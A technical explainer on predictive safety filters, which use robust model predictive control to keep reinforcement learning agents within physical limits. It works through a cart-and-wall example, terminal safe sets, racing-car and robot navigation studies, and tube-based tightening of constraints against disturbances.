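# Robust model predictive control as a safety filter for reinforcement learning agents

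## What a predictive safety filter does

A predictive safety filter is control software that sits between a decision-making program and a physical machine. At every time step, the program, usually a policy trained by reinforcement learning, proposes an action such as a steering angle or a motor torque. The filter then searches for a plan that starts with that action, stays within the machine's limits, and ends in a state the machine can safely hold for as long as necessary. If such a plan exists, the filter passes the action through unchanged; otherwise, it substitutes the nearest action that has such a plan.

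The filter is based on model predictive control (MPC), a branch of control theory. An MPC controller uses a model of the machine to plan a finite number of steps ahead, applies only the first action of the plan, then measures the machine's new state and plans again. Chemical plants and oil refineries have used MPC since the 1980s, and a large body of theory covers when such a controller stays within its limits. The filter applies that theory to reinforcement learning, which has very little such theory of its own.

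A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward that it receives after each action. It doesn't account for a wall or a torque limit unless the designer writes it into the reward, and even then a crash only lowers the reward. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without a model of the machine, as "none intrinsic". A common remedy within reinforcement learning is to limit the expected total of constraint violations, but this still allows individual crashes. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) adds that most safe-learning methods tie their guarantee to one policy, and so potentially to one task, which means a new task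 may need a new safety argument. A filter keeps the safety argument in a separate component, which can stay the same when the agent changes.

### A cart and a wall

Control engineers describe a machine by its state, a list of numbers that is enough, together with the coming actions, to predict what happens next. For a cart on a straight track the state is the position p in metres and the velocity v in metres per second. The action u is an acceleration, which stays constant for one second until the next decision. The model is the rule that turns the present state and action into the next state (the superscript plus means "one step later"):

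```
p⁺ = p + v + 0.5(u + w)
v⁺ = v + u + w
```

The disturbance w is anything that makes the real cart depart from the prediction, such as a gust, a slope or a wrongly measured mass. In this example w is always zero, so the prediction is exact. The constraints are that p may not exceed 10, where there is a wall, and that u must stay between −1 and +1, the limits of the motor. A policy is any rule that picks an action from the state. The policy here is rewarded for speed and always proposes u = +1.

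Checking only whether the next state is legal is not enough, because a collision can become unavoidable before any constraint is broken. Suppose the cart is at p = 5 with v = 3 and the agent proposes u = +1. The next position is p = 5 + 3 + 0.5 = 8.5, which is 1.5 m short of the wall, so the action passes the check. But the cart is now moving at 4 m/s. Stopping from speed v at full braking takes v²/2 metres, here 8 m. Even with the brakes fully on, the cart travels another 3.5 m in the next second and reaches p = 12, beyond the wall. *Data-Driven Safety Filters* gives the similar example of a car whose steering fails to match a curve for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road, but it may already be in a state from which it cannot stay there.

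Looking two steps ahead does not solve this. From p = 0 and v = 4, the cart can still stop at 8 m. If it accelerates once and then brakes, it passes through 4.5 m and 9 m, both allowed positions, but is still moving at 4 m/s when it reaches 9 m. Any fixed look-ahead fails in this way if the cart is fast enough. The check must therefore include a condition on the plan's final state.

A machine can remain safe indefinitely once it reaches a control-invariant set that contains no illegal states. A set is control-invariant if, from every state in it, some allowed action keeps the next state in the set.

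### The optimisation problem

Write x for the measured state, f for the model, X and U for the legal states and actions, and u_RL for the agent's proposal. N is the horizon, the number of steps in the plan, and S is the terminal safe set, a control-invariant set inside X. At every time step the filter solves

```
minimise over u₀, …, u_(N−1):    ‖u_RL − u₀‖

subject to    x₀ = x                                  (start)
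              x_(i+1) = f(x_i, u_i)   i = 0, …, N−1   (dynamics)
              x_i ∈ X                 i = 0, …, N−1   (state constraints)
              u_i ∈ U                 i = 0, …, N−1   (action limits)
              x_N ∈ S                                 (terminal condition)
```

and applies u₀.

The first line measures how far the applied action departs from the proposed one. Only u₀ appears in it, so the later actions may take any values the constraints permit without penalty. If the proposal can begin a valid plan, the minimum is zero and u₀ equals u_RL. The start condition makes the plan begin at the machine's current state. The dynamics line makes the plan physically possible by requiring each planned state to follow from the one before. The next two lines keep every planned state and action within the limits. The terminal condition covers the time after step N by requiring the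 plan to end where a known simple rule, the terminal controller, can take over and keep satisfying the constraints. Wabersich and Zeilinger's version adds a line that restricts the plan to states and actions where the model is accurate. This line is unnecessary if the model is perfect.

The scheme is trustworthy because a solution at one step implies a solution at the next, a property called recursive feasibility. Suppose the filter has found a plan and the machine applies its first action. The model is exact, so the machine reaches x₁ as planned. The remaining N−1 actions still lead into S without violating the constraints, and from inside S some allowed action keeps the state in S. Adding that action to the end gives a complete N-step plan, whatever the agent proposes next. By induction, if the problem has a solution when the machine is switched on, the constraints hold at every later step.

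The leftover plan is a backup that the machine normally never carries out, because a new plan replaces it at every step. The cart can move anywhere on the track without entering S, as long as it could still get there. To the agent, the machine and the filter together form a new machine with no constraints. Wabersich and Zeilinger call this the "safe system", and any reinforcement learning algorithm can train on it without modification.

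### The filter at work on the cart

Let the terminal set S be the set of states in which the cart stands still before the wall, with v = 0 and p at most 10. The terminal controller is u = 0. A resting point is the simplest terminal set. Wabersich and colleagues warn that it can be rather conservative, but it is sufficient for this example.

At p = 2 and v = 1 the proposal +1 passes even with N = 3. The plan +1, −1, −1 takes the cart through 3.5 m and 5 m to a stop at 5.5 m. At p = 5 and v = 3, where the one-step check failed, the answer depends on the horizon:

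| N | Action returned | Planned positions (m) | Planned velocities (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no solution | – | – |
| 3 | −1 | 7.5, 9, 9.5 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 4 | −0.83 | 7.58, 9.25, 9.92, 10 | 2.17, 1.17, 0.17, 0 |
| 5 | −0.80 | 7.6, 9.3, 10, 10, 9.9 | 2.2, 1.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0 |

With N = 2 the cart would have to lose 3 m/s in two seconds, which the motor cannot do. The state is still safe, because full braking stops the cart half a metre short of the wall, but stopping takes three seconds. With N = 3 exactly one plan exists, which is to brake fully throughout. A fourth step allows slightly gentler braking in the first second. The best plan then brakes fully in the second and third seconds and loses the remaining speed in the fourth, so the cart stops at 12.5 + 3u₀. Keeping that at or below 10 requires u₀ ≤ −0.83.

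When N is 5 or more, the cart has time to back away from the wall, so its stopping point no longer matters. The limit on u₀ now comes from the position after three seconds, which is 12 + 2.5u₀ even with full braking in the second and third seconds. This means u₀ can be at most −0.80. Later actions can't change that position, so a horizon of 50 would also give −0.80.

The same pattern appears in a more complicated system, a simulated inverted pendulum. Wabersich and colleagues computed the set of states from which the filter finds a plan at horizons of 2, 5 and 20 steps. The set grew with the horizon and converged to the largest control-invariant set the constraints allow. A longer horizon therefore makes up for a small terminal set, but it takes more computing time.

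The five-step plan also has a flaw. In its third entry, the cart is exactly at the wall and still moving at 0.2 m/s. The optimisation allows this because it checks positions only at whole seconds, and one second later the cart is back at the wall, at 10 m. Between those checks, the cart goes 5 cm past the wall under the planned braking of 0.4 m/s², and it would go 2 cm past even under full braking. If the agent keeps proposing +1, the filter returns −0.80, −1, −1, −0.4 and then alternates between +0.4 and −0.4, so the cart crosses the wall every other second.

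For this cart, the error never exceeds 12.5 cm (the maximum deceleration times the square of the time step, divided by eight). A margin of that width in front of the wall removes it, and halving the time step cuts it to a quarter. Enforcing the wall constraint at every instant would have changed the first answer only from −0.80 to −0.81. The cart's equations are exact for constant acceleration, but for most machines designers usually obtain the step-by-step model by numerically approximating a differential equation, which introduces a second error of this kind. Wabersich and colleagues note that the accuracy of that approximation can affect the safety guarantee.

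"Minimal intervention" also means only that the filter minimises the deviation at the present step. In the pendulum study, an adversarial input applied full torque one way and then the other for six seconds. An idealised filter, given all future inputs in advance, overrode the input for roughly the first two seconds and then let everything through. Its total deviation was far below that of any filter that could be built. In practice, the agent's future inputs are seldom known. When they are, as with a prerecorded test signal, the designer can add the later deviations to the objective.

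### How it differs from ordinary predictive control

The constraints above are those of a standard MPC problem, but the objective differs. An ordinary MPC controller for the cart would minimise a sum over the whole plan, such as distance from a target plus energy used, and the engineer would want the cart to follow the resulting plan closely. Such a controller does the task and keeps the cart within its limits in one computation. The filter leaves the task to the agent and only needs a plan that satisfies the constraints, so several plans may serve equally well. For example, the five-step plan above could have braked fully in its fourth second without increasing the objective.

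This matters most when nobody can write the task as a cost function suited to optimisation. The reward may be discontinuous, or it may only be measurable afterwards. MPC struggles with both, while a filter doesn't use the reward at all. Wabersich and Zeilinger also argue that keeping a system safe is in general less complex than controlling it well, and they compare the filter to a driver assistance system that can overrule a student driver. The filter saves design effort, but the computer still has to solve an optimisation problem at every time step. With linear dynamics like the cart's, and constraints and a terminal set bounded by flat faces, this problem is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly. With nonlinear dynamics it is generally nonconvex, and Wabersich and colleagues consider solving it reliably in real time the central challenge of the method.

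Two other families of safety filter do most of their computation beforehand by computing the safe set explicitly. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability starts from the illegal states and works backwards to find every state from which reaching them is unavoidable. The remaining states form the largest safe set, but the usual computation runs on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A control barrier function is positive inside a safe set and zero on its edge, and the filter admits only actions that do not let its value fall too fast. This takes very little computation at run time, but such a function is hard to find for nonlinear machines with limited actions, and the set it describes is often smaller than it could be. For a cart moving forwards, the safe set can be written by hand as 10 − p ≥ v²/2, so a predictive filter is unnecessary. Nobody can write the set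 by hand for a machine with a dozen state variables, but the predictive filter does not need an explicit description, because a state belongs to its safe set if the optimisation has a solution. On the pendulum, which has two state variables, the reachability computation took about a minute on a laptop. Of the realisable filters Wabersich and colleagues compared, the predictive filter with N = 20 altered the input least, but it needed several orders of magnitude more online computation. With N = 2 it altered the input most.

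### Where the method came from

Wabersich and Zeilinger first presented the method in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018), which treated linear models with bounded disturbances. The scheme tests whether a proposed action leads to a state from which a safe trajectory to a known safe set exists. If it does not, the scheme modifies the action as little as necessary. Wabersich and Zeilinger remarked that the result can be seen as a "safety filter". The nonlinear version followed the same year, first under the title *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*. That paper introduced the term "predictive safety filter", which also appears in its later title.

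Neither paper presents the architecture as new. Wabersich and Zeilinger trace it to Seto and colleagues (1998), who switched between a safety controller and experimental controllers so that engineers could tune the experimental ones on a running system. They credit Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004) and Wieland and Allgöwer (2007) with work that led to control barrier functions, and also credit Wieland and Allgöwer with a similar notion of a safe system. Gillula and Tomlin (2011) applied the idea to learning agents, using a precomputed safe set and a control policy that could override the learner to keep the system inside it. Fisac and colleagues developed that framework further. The most closely related methods named are the prediction-based mechanisms of Mannucci and colleagues (2018) and of Li and Bastani (2019). Li and Bastani's mechanism simulates a fixed backup policy, whereas the filter uses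 optimisation. The 2018 papers replaced the precomputed set with a new plan computed at every step.

The first nonlinear demonstration was a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing from hanging (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees) without passing 185 degrees. The terminal safe set was a region around the hanging position, where the motor could switch off, and the horizon was 20 steps. Wabersich and Zeilinger report that the agent brought the pendulum upright after eight episodes, about 30 seconds in total, without violating a constraint, and that the same learning policy violated constraints when it ran without the filter. The filter intervened less often as data improved the model. A later version of the paper added a simulated quadrotor with 4 inputs and 12 state variables, too many for a grid over the state space. The tutorial by Schoellig and colleagues, published eight years later,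 states the disturbance-free problem in essentially the form given above.

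## Choosing the terminal safe set and its controller

When the terminal set contained only resting states, the filter on the cart needed a five-step horizon to find −0.80, the mildest safe correction at p = 5 and v = 3. With a larger terminal set that includes moving states, the filter can find the same correction with a shorter horizon, because the plan doesn't have to bring the cart to rest. The designer has to construct this larger set before the machine runs.

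### Three conditions on the set

Every terminal set S must lie inside the set X of legal states. Designers also impose one of three further conditions. In these conditions, κ denotes the terminal controller and f denotes the model.

- S is *invariant under κ* if, for every x in S, κ(x) is a legal action and f(x, κ(x)) is again in S.
- S is *control-invariant*, as assumed so far, if for every x in S some legal action u puts f(x, u) in S.
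- S is *safe under κ* if, from every x in S, applying κ for ever keeps all states and actions legal, even if the state leaves S.

If there are disturbances, the chosen condition must hold for every w within the disturbance bound W.

Invariance under κ is the easiest to check because κ is a fixed rule. The designer substitutes κ into the model and looks for a state in the set from which the system would leave it. The machine can also run κ without an optimiser.

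Control invariance requires that some allowed action keeps the system in the set, without fixing the controller in advance, so it permits larger sets. The maximal control-invariant set contains every state from which the system can satisfy its constraints forever, so no valid terminal set is larger. Control invariance is enough to prove recursive feasibility, but the set doesn't specify which action is safe, so the optimiser has to find one.

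Wabersich and Zeilinger require only that κ keep the system safe from every state in S, even if the system leaves S. In their swing-up task, S was a box around the hanging position, with angles up to 30 degrees either way and speeds up to 30 degrees per second. With the motor off, a pendulum at 30 degrees that is still swinging outwards leaves this box at once. The condition allows this as long as the free swing stays between −60 and 185 degrees, the limits of the task. In effect, S only has to lie inside a control-invariant set made up of all the states that κ visits from S. The designer does not need to know the shape of that set, and can start from expert knowledge, such as a region from which a known emergency stop works.

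The filter then loses its guarantee of recursive feasibility. Suppose S contains only states in which the cart is at or before 9.5 m and moving forwards at exactly 1 m/s, and κ brakes the cart. From 9.5 m, κ stops the cart safely at the wall, but a filter with N = 1 has no solution. To end the step in S, the cart would have to hold 1 m/s, which would take it to 10.5 m. A filter with such a set needs a fallback for the steps at which the optimisation fails.

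### From resting states to ellipsoids

The easiest terminal safe set to construct is a single resting state. The designer solves x = f(x, u) for a state x and a constant action u that keeps the system there, and u serves as the terminal controller. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot rest in the air, but it can circle, and Wabersich and colleagues list safe periodic orbits among the alternatives to a resting state.

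An ellipsoid around a resting state allows the plan to end in motion. The standard recipe starts with a linear approximation of the machine near that state. Measure x from the resting state and choose a linear controller u = −Kx, for example a linear-quadratic regulator, which balances deviation against effort. Then find a matrix P such that V(x) = xᵀPx shrinks at every step, so that V(x⁺) ≤ ρV(x) for some ρ below 1. For a given K this only means solving a linear matrix equation. Every set {xᵀPx ≤ α} is then invariant under the controller in the linear model, whatever the value of α, and the designer increases α until the ellipsoid touches a constraint. The largest value of hᵀx on the ellipsoid is √(α·hᵀP⁻¹h), so a constraint hᵀx ≤ b permits

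```
α ≤ b² / (hᵀP⁻¹h)
```

The largest allowed α is the smallest of these limits. The same formula applies to action limits, with a row of K in place of h.

For the simulated inverted pendulum, Wabersich and colleagues obtained α = 1.31, the value at which the ellipse reaches the torque limit. They then used nonlinear optimisation to confirm that the ellipse is invariant for the nonlinear pendulum model as well as for its linear approximation. The ellipse covers only about 17% of the rectangle of allowed angles and speeds.

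On the cart, let y be the position relative to a chosen resting point. The controller u = −0.75y − 1.125v is paired with V = 0.75y² + 0.75yv + 0.4375v², and it reduces V to exactly a quarter of its value at each step. The motor limit |u| ≤ 1 allows the ellipse V ≤ α for α up to 1/3. At α = 1/3, the ellipse extends 0.88 m to either side of the resting point and includes speeds up to 1.15 m/s. The resting point must therefore be at least 0.88 m from the wall, unless the designer shrinks the ellipse.

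### Why an ellipsoid can be too small

Disturbances add a lower limit. Suppose the controller multiplies √V by at most √ρ in one step, and the disturbance adds at most d. Since √V behaves like a length, the two effects combine as

```
√V(x⁺) ≤ √ρ·√V(x) + d
```

For a state in the set, √V(x) is at most √α. The next state is certain to be in the set as well if √ρ·√α + d ≤ √α, which rearranges to

```
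√α ≥ d / (1 − √ρ)
```

The controller's pull at the edge of the ellipsoid grows with the ellipsoid's size, while the push from the disturbance stays the same. If the ellipsoid is too small, the disturbance can therefore push the state out of it. A single resting state is an ellipsoid with α = 0, so any nonzero disturbance pushes the state out.

The constraints limit α from above and the disturbance limits it from below. If the lower limit exceeds the upper one, this controller and this P yield no robust terminal set. For the cart, d equals the largest disturbance, w̄, in m/s². The table compares the controller above with a gentler one:

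| | Firm controller | Gentle controller |
|---|---|---|
| Action u | −0.75y − 1.125v | −0.14y − 0.43v |
| Contraction √ρ | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Largest ellipse: half-length, top speed | 0.88 m, 1.15 m/s | 6.33 m, 2.67 m/s |
| Smallest ellipse for w̄ = 0.1: half-length | 0.31 m | 1.59 m |
| Largest w̄ for which an ellipse exists | 0.29 | 0.40 |

The gentle controller stays within the motor limit over a much larger region, but it corrects errors slowly, so even its smallest ellipse needs 1.59 m of free track ahead of the resting point. The factor 1/(1 − √ρ) rises steeply as ρ approaches 1. It is about 200 at ρ = 0.99, the rate Wabersich and Zeilinger assumed when they tightened the pendulum's constraints.

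The condition is exact for the cart because the controller shrinks V by the same factor in every direction. It may be stricter than necessary for other machines, since the disturbance may push in a direction that the controller corrects quickly. Even if no robust ellipsoid exists, a robust set of another shape may.

### Polytopes and enlarged sets

For a linear model with flat-faced constraints, a backward recursion computes the maximal control-invariant set as a polytope (a region bounded by flat faces), provided the recursion stops. It starts with all states that satisfy the constraints, deletes those from which no allowed action leads to a remaining state, and repeats the deletion until the set no longer changes.

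Give the cart a speed limit of 4 m/s in both directions. The recursion starts from p ≤ 10. Full braking is the best action at the wall, so each pass adds one inequality:

```
pass 1:   p + v  ≤ 10.5
pass 2:   p + 2v ≤ 12
pass 3:   p + 3v ≤ 14.5
pass 4:   p + 4v ≤ 18
pass 5:   no change
```

These lines follow the curve 10 − p = v²/2, the stopping distance at full braking, and stay within 12.5 cm of it. The cart can overrun the wall by the same 12.5 cm between whole-second checks. Without a speed limit, the recursion never ends, because pass k always adds the constraint p + kv ≤ 10 + k²/2.

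To make the set robust, each pass keeps a state only if a single action works for every disturbance. On the cart without a speed limit, the worst disturbance reduces the available braking to 1 − w̄, and the inequalities become p + kv ≤ 10 + (1 − w̄)k²/2. This set still allows forward motion for any w̄ below 1, whereas the two ellipses failed at w̄ = 0.29 and 0.40. They failed because of their shape and linear controllers, since the motor can counteract much larger disturbances.

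The recursion requires much more computation in higher dimensions, because each pass has to eliminate the action from a system of inequalities and the number of faces can grow quickly. Fixing a linear controller in advance avoids the elimination but gives a smaller set. The recursion can't be stopped early, because the intermediate sets can contain unsafe states. After the first pass, the cart's set still contains p = 5 with v = 4, although the cart needs 8 m to stop.

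A recursion that grows outwards from a small safe set avoids this problem, because every intermediate set is valid. Wabersich and Zeilinger proved that, for linear models, the union of the terminal set and the states from which the filter finds a plan is also a safe set. The designer can use this union as the next terminal set and repeat. Starting from the resting states, one round with N = 1 gives all legal states with |v| ≤ 1 and p + v/2 ≤ 10, which are the states from which the cart can stop in one second.

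A variant that needs less computation stores the states along safe trajectories. Wabersich and colleagues point to methods that enlarge the terminal set with earlier solutions of the optimisation or with paths the machine has taken, so the set can keep growing during learning. If the model is linear and the constraints and the original terminal set are convex, the average of two safe states is also safe, because the average of their plans satisfies the same constraints. A few stored trajectories can therefore be enough to certify a whole region as safe. For example, the three-step plan from p = 5 and v = 3 passes through 7.5 m at 2 m/s. Averaging that state with rest at 9.5 m gives 8.5 m at 1 m/s, from which the cart can stop at 9 m.

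### Set size against horizon

On the cart, each round of enlargement from the resting states is worth exactly one step of horizon. At p = 5 and v = 3, with the agent proposing +1, the filter returns:

| Terminal set | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting states | – | – | −1 | −0.83 | −0.80 |
| Resting states, enlarged once | – | −1 | −0.83 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Resting states, enlarged twice | −1 | −0.83 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
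| Maximal control-invariant set | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |

With the maximal set, N = 1 is enough, because the inequalities that define the set already account for the constraints at later steps. After one step the cart is at 8 + 0.5u with speed 3 + u. The tightest inequality, p + 2v ≤ 12, becomes 14 + 2.5u ≤ 12, so u can be at most −0.80.

For linear models with a few state variables, computing a large terminal set in advance is generally better than using a longer horizon. With many state variables or nonlinear dynamics, the maximal set is usually too hard to compute, so the practical choice is a moderately sized ellipsoid with a longer horizon.

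### A terminal set for a racing car

In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) chose a terminal safe set and controller for a 1:28 scale radio-controlled car on a track 0.80 m wide. They describe constructing the invariant set as the main difficulty in designing the filter. Their model had six state variables and included nonlinear tyre forces, which matter in aggressive cornering.

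Tearle and colleagues used steady driving in place of a resting state. They described the car relative to the track's centre line, by its sideways offset, heading error, forward and sideways speed, and rate of turn. For each curvature of the track, the car can follow the centre line at constant speed with a particular steering angle and motor command. That steady state alone would satisfy the invariance condition, but they judged it too restrictive and enlarged it as follows:

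1. They linearised the model at 21 curvatures, covering the range from the tightest left-hand bend to the tightest right-hand bend.
2. A semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation over matrices, found one K and one P for all 21 cases. It maximised the volume of the ellipsoid while respecting the track edges and the limits on steering and motor. It also required V to fall at each step by a margin meant to cover the linearisation error.
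3. They checked the result on the nonlinear model by searching the ellipsoid, across the full range of curvatures, for the state with the highest V one step later. A value above 1 would mean that the state had escaped, and they would have had to shrink the ellipsoid.

This search, run from 1,000 random starting points, never found a value above 1. That is good evidence of invariance but not proof, because such a search can stop at a local maximum and miss a worse state elsewhere.

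The ellipsoid is also only invariant while the curvature stays constant. Where one segment meets the next, the steady state jumps and the ellipsoid moves with it. Tearle and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the controller compensated for the jumps. They also made the track edges and the terminal condition soft constraints, which can be violated at a penalty, so that the optimisation always had a solution. Because of the jumps and the soft constraints, the formal guarantee doesn't cover the car as they drove it.

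The filter planned 60 steps ahead at 80 steps per second, or three quarters of a second. In the first test, a person drove with a joystick and deliberately failed to steer around corners or swerved towards the wall. The filter kept the car on the track for the whole lap and followed the driver's commands when they were safe. In the second test, a neural network learned to imitate an expert racing controller while driving the real car. At first it tried to cut corners and the filter intervened repeatedly, but after a few rounds of training the filter made almost no major interventions. Tearle and colleagues report no run with only the steady state as the terminal set, so the tests don't show how much of the filter's performance came from the ellipsoid and how much from the 60-step horizon.

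### Terminal sets for surroundings seen for the first time

The racing car's terminal set depends on knowing the track in advance, but a delivery robot discovers obstacles as it drives, and each one changes which states are safe. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, computes a new terminal set from every local map produced by the robot's sensors. The MPC in this work plans a path to a goal and does not filter a learning agent, but the terminal set has the same role as in a safety filter.

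The simplest terminal condition would be to stop within the visible free space. Derajić considers this restrictive because every plan must end nearly at rest, and some vehicles cannot stop at all. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives the maximal safe set, but computing it takes one to two seconds per map, while the planner runs ten times a second. The method therefore computes these sets beforehand and trains neural networks to reproduce them.

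Derajić recorded 2,500 maps, each 6 m by 6 m, in a simulated warehouse and expanded the set to 20,000 by rotating and mirroring them. For each map, a numerical solver computed a value function V, which is zero or positive exactly where the robot can avoid collision forever. A large network with about 4.8 million parameters was trained to take a map as input and output the roughly 3,600 parameters of a small network, which represents V for that map. While the robot drives, the large network runs once per planning step and takes about 2 ms. The optimiser then evaluates only the small network, requiring V to be at least zero at the end of the plan. When Derajić used a single large network inside the optimiser instead, each plan took about 1.6 s, compared with 5.5 ms for the two-network design.

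The planner uses only the sign of V, so Derajić weighted the training towards states where V is close to zero. In validation, this reduced the share of states wrongly classified as safe from 2.0% to 1.6%. The remaining errors mean the set is not strictly control-invariant, and Derajić assesses recursive feasibility only by experiment. A later method in the dissertation computes V as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a learned nonnegative correction. The resulting set cannot include a state inside a mapped obstacle, but it can still include one from which a collision is unavoidable.

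On a real delivery robot, Derajić compared the learned set with two planners that used only the distance to obstacles. One kept this distance positive at every planned step, and the other also limited how fast it could shrink. Each planner attempted ten obstacle layouts at each horizon, with planning steps of 0.1 seconds. The table gives the number of layouts in which the robot reached its goal:

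| Planner | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Distance, with limited approach rate | 0 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Learned terminal set | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The model in these trials moves at a constant 0.5 m/s and has a minimum turning radius of 2 m. A five-step plan covers only 25 cm, so without a terminal set the planner reacts to an obstacle long after it should have started to turn. In 100 simulated runs per setting, the learned set also worked in a house that was not in the training data, with a modest drop in success. Because neither of the other planners had a terminal safe set, the trials show that having one helps, but not whether a learned set does better than one built by hand.

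### Signs of a poor choice

A terminal set that is too small makes the filter intervene far from any constraint. With the resting states as the terminal set and N = 3, every plan must stop the cart within three seconds, so the filter holds it to 2 m/s even a kilometre from the wall. If the cart starts at more than 3 m/s, the optimisation has no solution anywhere on the track, although most of those states are safe. In the pendulum study by Wabersich and colleagues, the predictive filter that altered the input most had only two steps to reach a terminal ellipse covering about 23% of the rectangle of allowed states.

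Designers can test whether the terminal set is the limiting factor by recording the states in which the filter intervened and solving the same problems again with a longer horizon. If the corrections become smaller, it was, but if they stay the same, a larger terminal set would probably help little.

A terminal set is too large if it contains states from which a violation is unavoidable. The filter then gives no early warning and rarely intervenes until the optimisation suddenly has no solution. The one-step check that failed on the cart at p = 5 and v = 3 is such a filter, with N = 1 and all legal positions as its terminal set. The distance-only planners in Derajić's trials behaved the same way. In one layout that Derajić examined closely, their measured distance to the obstacle stayed positive until a collision was imminent, by which time the planner with the learned terminal set had already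 begun to steer around the obstacle.

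## Tightening the constraints against disturbances

A good terminal set makes the end of the plan safe, but the earlier steps still rely on the machine being where the plan predicts. Suppose the disturbance w on the cart can now take any value between −0.1 and +0.1 m/s² and can change every second. In practice, this bound usually has to come from data. The calculations below also assume that the filter measures p and v exactly.

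### One gust is enough

When the cart is at p = 4 with v = 3 and the agent proposes +1, a filter that ignores disturbances returns −0.43, using a horizon of N = 6 and the resting states as the terminal set. Its plan then brakes fully for three seconds, passes through 9.93 m and touches the wall at 10 m in the fourth second.

If a gust accelerates the cart by 0.1 m/s² during the first second only, the cart reaches 6.84 m at 2.67 m/s instead of the planned 6.79 m at 2.57 m/s. Even with full braking and no further gusts, its next positions are 9.01, 10.18 and 10.35 m. Replanning every second doesn't help, because no safe plan exists after the gust.

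The filter caused this by leaving itself no slack. Its objective is to stay as close as possible to the agent's proposed action, and the closest permitted action usually lies at the limit of some constraint. Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues (2019) note in *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* that MPC without any allowance for disturbances can tolerate small ones under suitable conditions, but that with hard limits on the state this tolerance can be arbitrarily small or absent.

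### Planning for a blind controller

An obvious fix is to accept a sequence of actions only if it satisfies the constraints for every possible sequence of disturbances. On the cart, a constant gust of 0.1 m/s² shifts the position by 0.05k² metres after k seconds, which is 5 cm after one second, 1.8 m after six and 5 m after ten. If the track had a second wall at p = 0, a ten-step plan would have to end exactly at the midpoint, and no eleven-step plan would satisfy the constraints from any state. A fixed sequence also can't guarantee that the cart ends at rest, because disturbances can change its final speed by up to 0.1 m/s for every second of the plan.

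These figures are far too pessimistic because a fixed sequence assumes that the cart's state won't be measured again until the plan ends. The filter measures it again after one second and corrects the error while it is still 5 cm. *Robust Dynamic Optimization* (Diehl, 2024) lists two separate challenges: satisfying the constraints under every disturbance, and predicting how later feedback will respond.

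How much performance a robust plan loses by fixing its actions in advance depends on the machine and the horizon. *An Efficient Algorithm for Tube-based Robust Nonlinear Optimal Control* (Messerer and Diehl, 2021) gives an example with a height constraint in which the plan without disturbances achieves a force of 260.07 kN and the robust plan with fixed actions achieves 253.23 kN, a loss of under 3%. On the cart, errors grow with the square of time, so long fixed plans are useless.

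The exact solution is to optimise over policies, so that the plan specifies an action for every history of disturbances. Köhler and colleagues describe this min–max approach as conceptually appealing but computationally prohibitive. Even if the disturbance w could take only its two extreme values, a 20-step plan would have to cover more than a million sequences.

### A fixed rule for correcting errors

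Tube-based MPC avoids that computation by choosing the form of the reaction in advance. It assumes that the machine will follow the plan with a linear correction:

```
applied action = u_i + K (true state − planned state)
```

Here u_i is the planned action and K is a matrix that the designer picks beforehand. Let e_i be the difference between the true and the planned state at step i, and write the linear model as x⁺ = Ax + Bu + δ, where δ is a disturbance from the set W. Subtracting the planned motion from the true motion gives

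```
e_(i+1) = Φ e_i + δ_i        with  Φ = A + BK
```

The planned actions have cancelled. The error depends only on K and on the disturbances, so the designer can compute where it may lie before the machine ever runs:

```
E₀ = {0}
E_(i+1) = Φ E_i ⊕ W
```

The symbol ⊕ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other. The tube is the sequence of sets formed by placing E_i around the planned state x_i for each i. It contains the true state for any disturbances within their bound.

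The filter then imposes stricter limits on the plan:

```
x_i ∈ X ⊖ E_i             (planned states)
u_i ∈ U ⊖ K E_i           (planned actions)
x_N ∈ S_N                 (planned final state)
```

The set X ⊖ E_i contains the states that stay in X when any element of E_i is added to them. For a linear constraint hᵀx ≤ b, the tightening subtracts the largest value of hᵀe over all e in E_i from b. The actions also need a margin because the correction uses some of the motor's range. The last planned state must lie in the terminal set S_N, which has its own margin.

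Tightening changes only the right-hand sides of the constraints, so the optimisation problem has as many variables as before and takes about as long to solve.

The filter replans from the measured state at every step, so the error at the start of each plan is zero and the applied action is u₀. This version of the scheme therefore never applies the correction, and uses K only to compute the margins and to prove that they are wide enough.

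### The margins on the cart

Take K = (−1, −1.5), which brakes for every metre ahead of the plan and for every metre per second above its speed. With this choice

```
Φ = |  0.5    0.25 |        Φ² = 0
    | −1     −0.5  |
```

and the correction removes any error in exactly two steps. A disturbance w first produces an error of (0.5, 1)w in position and speed. One step later the error is (0.5, −1)w, and then it is zero. At any moment only the last two disturbances matter, which caps the position error at 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 m. The correction itself needs 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m/s² for the newest disturbance and another 0.1 for the one before it.

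| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position margin with fixed actions (m) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.80 |
| Position margin with feedback (m) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Action margin with feedback (m/s²) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – |

The plan may use the full motor range in the first second, up to 0.8 in the next second and up to 0.7 after that, and it must stop at or before 9.9 m. From p = 4 and v = 3, this filter returns −0.77 instead of −0.43.

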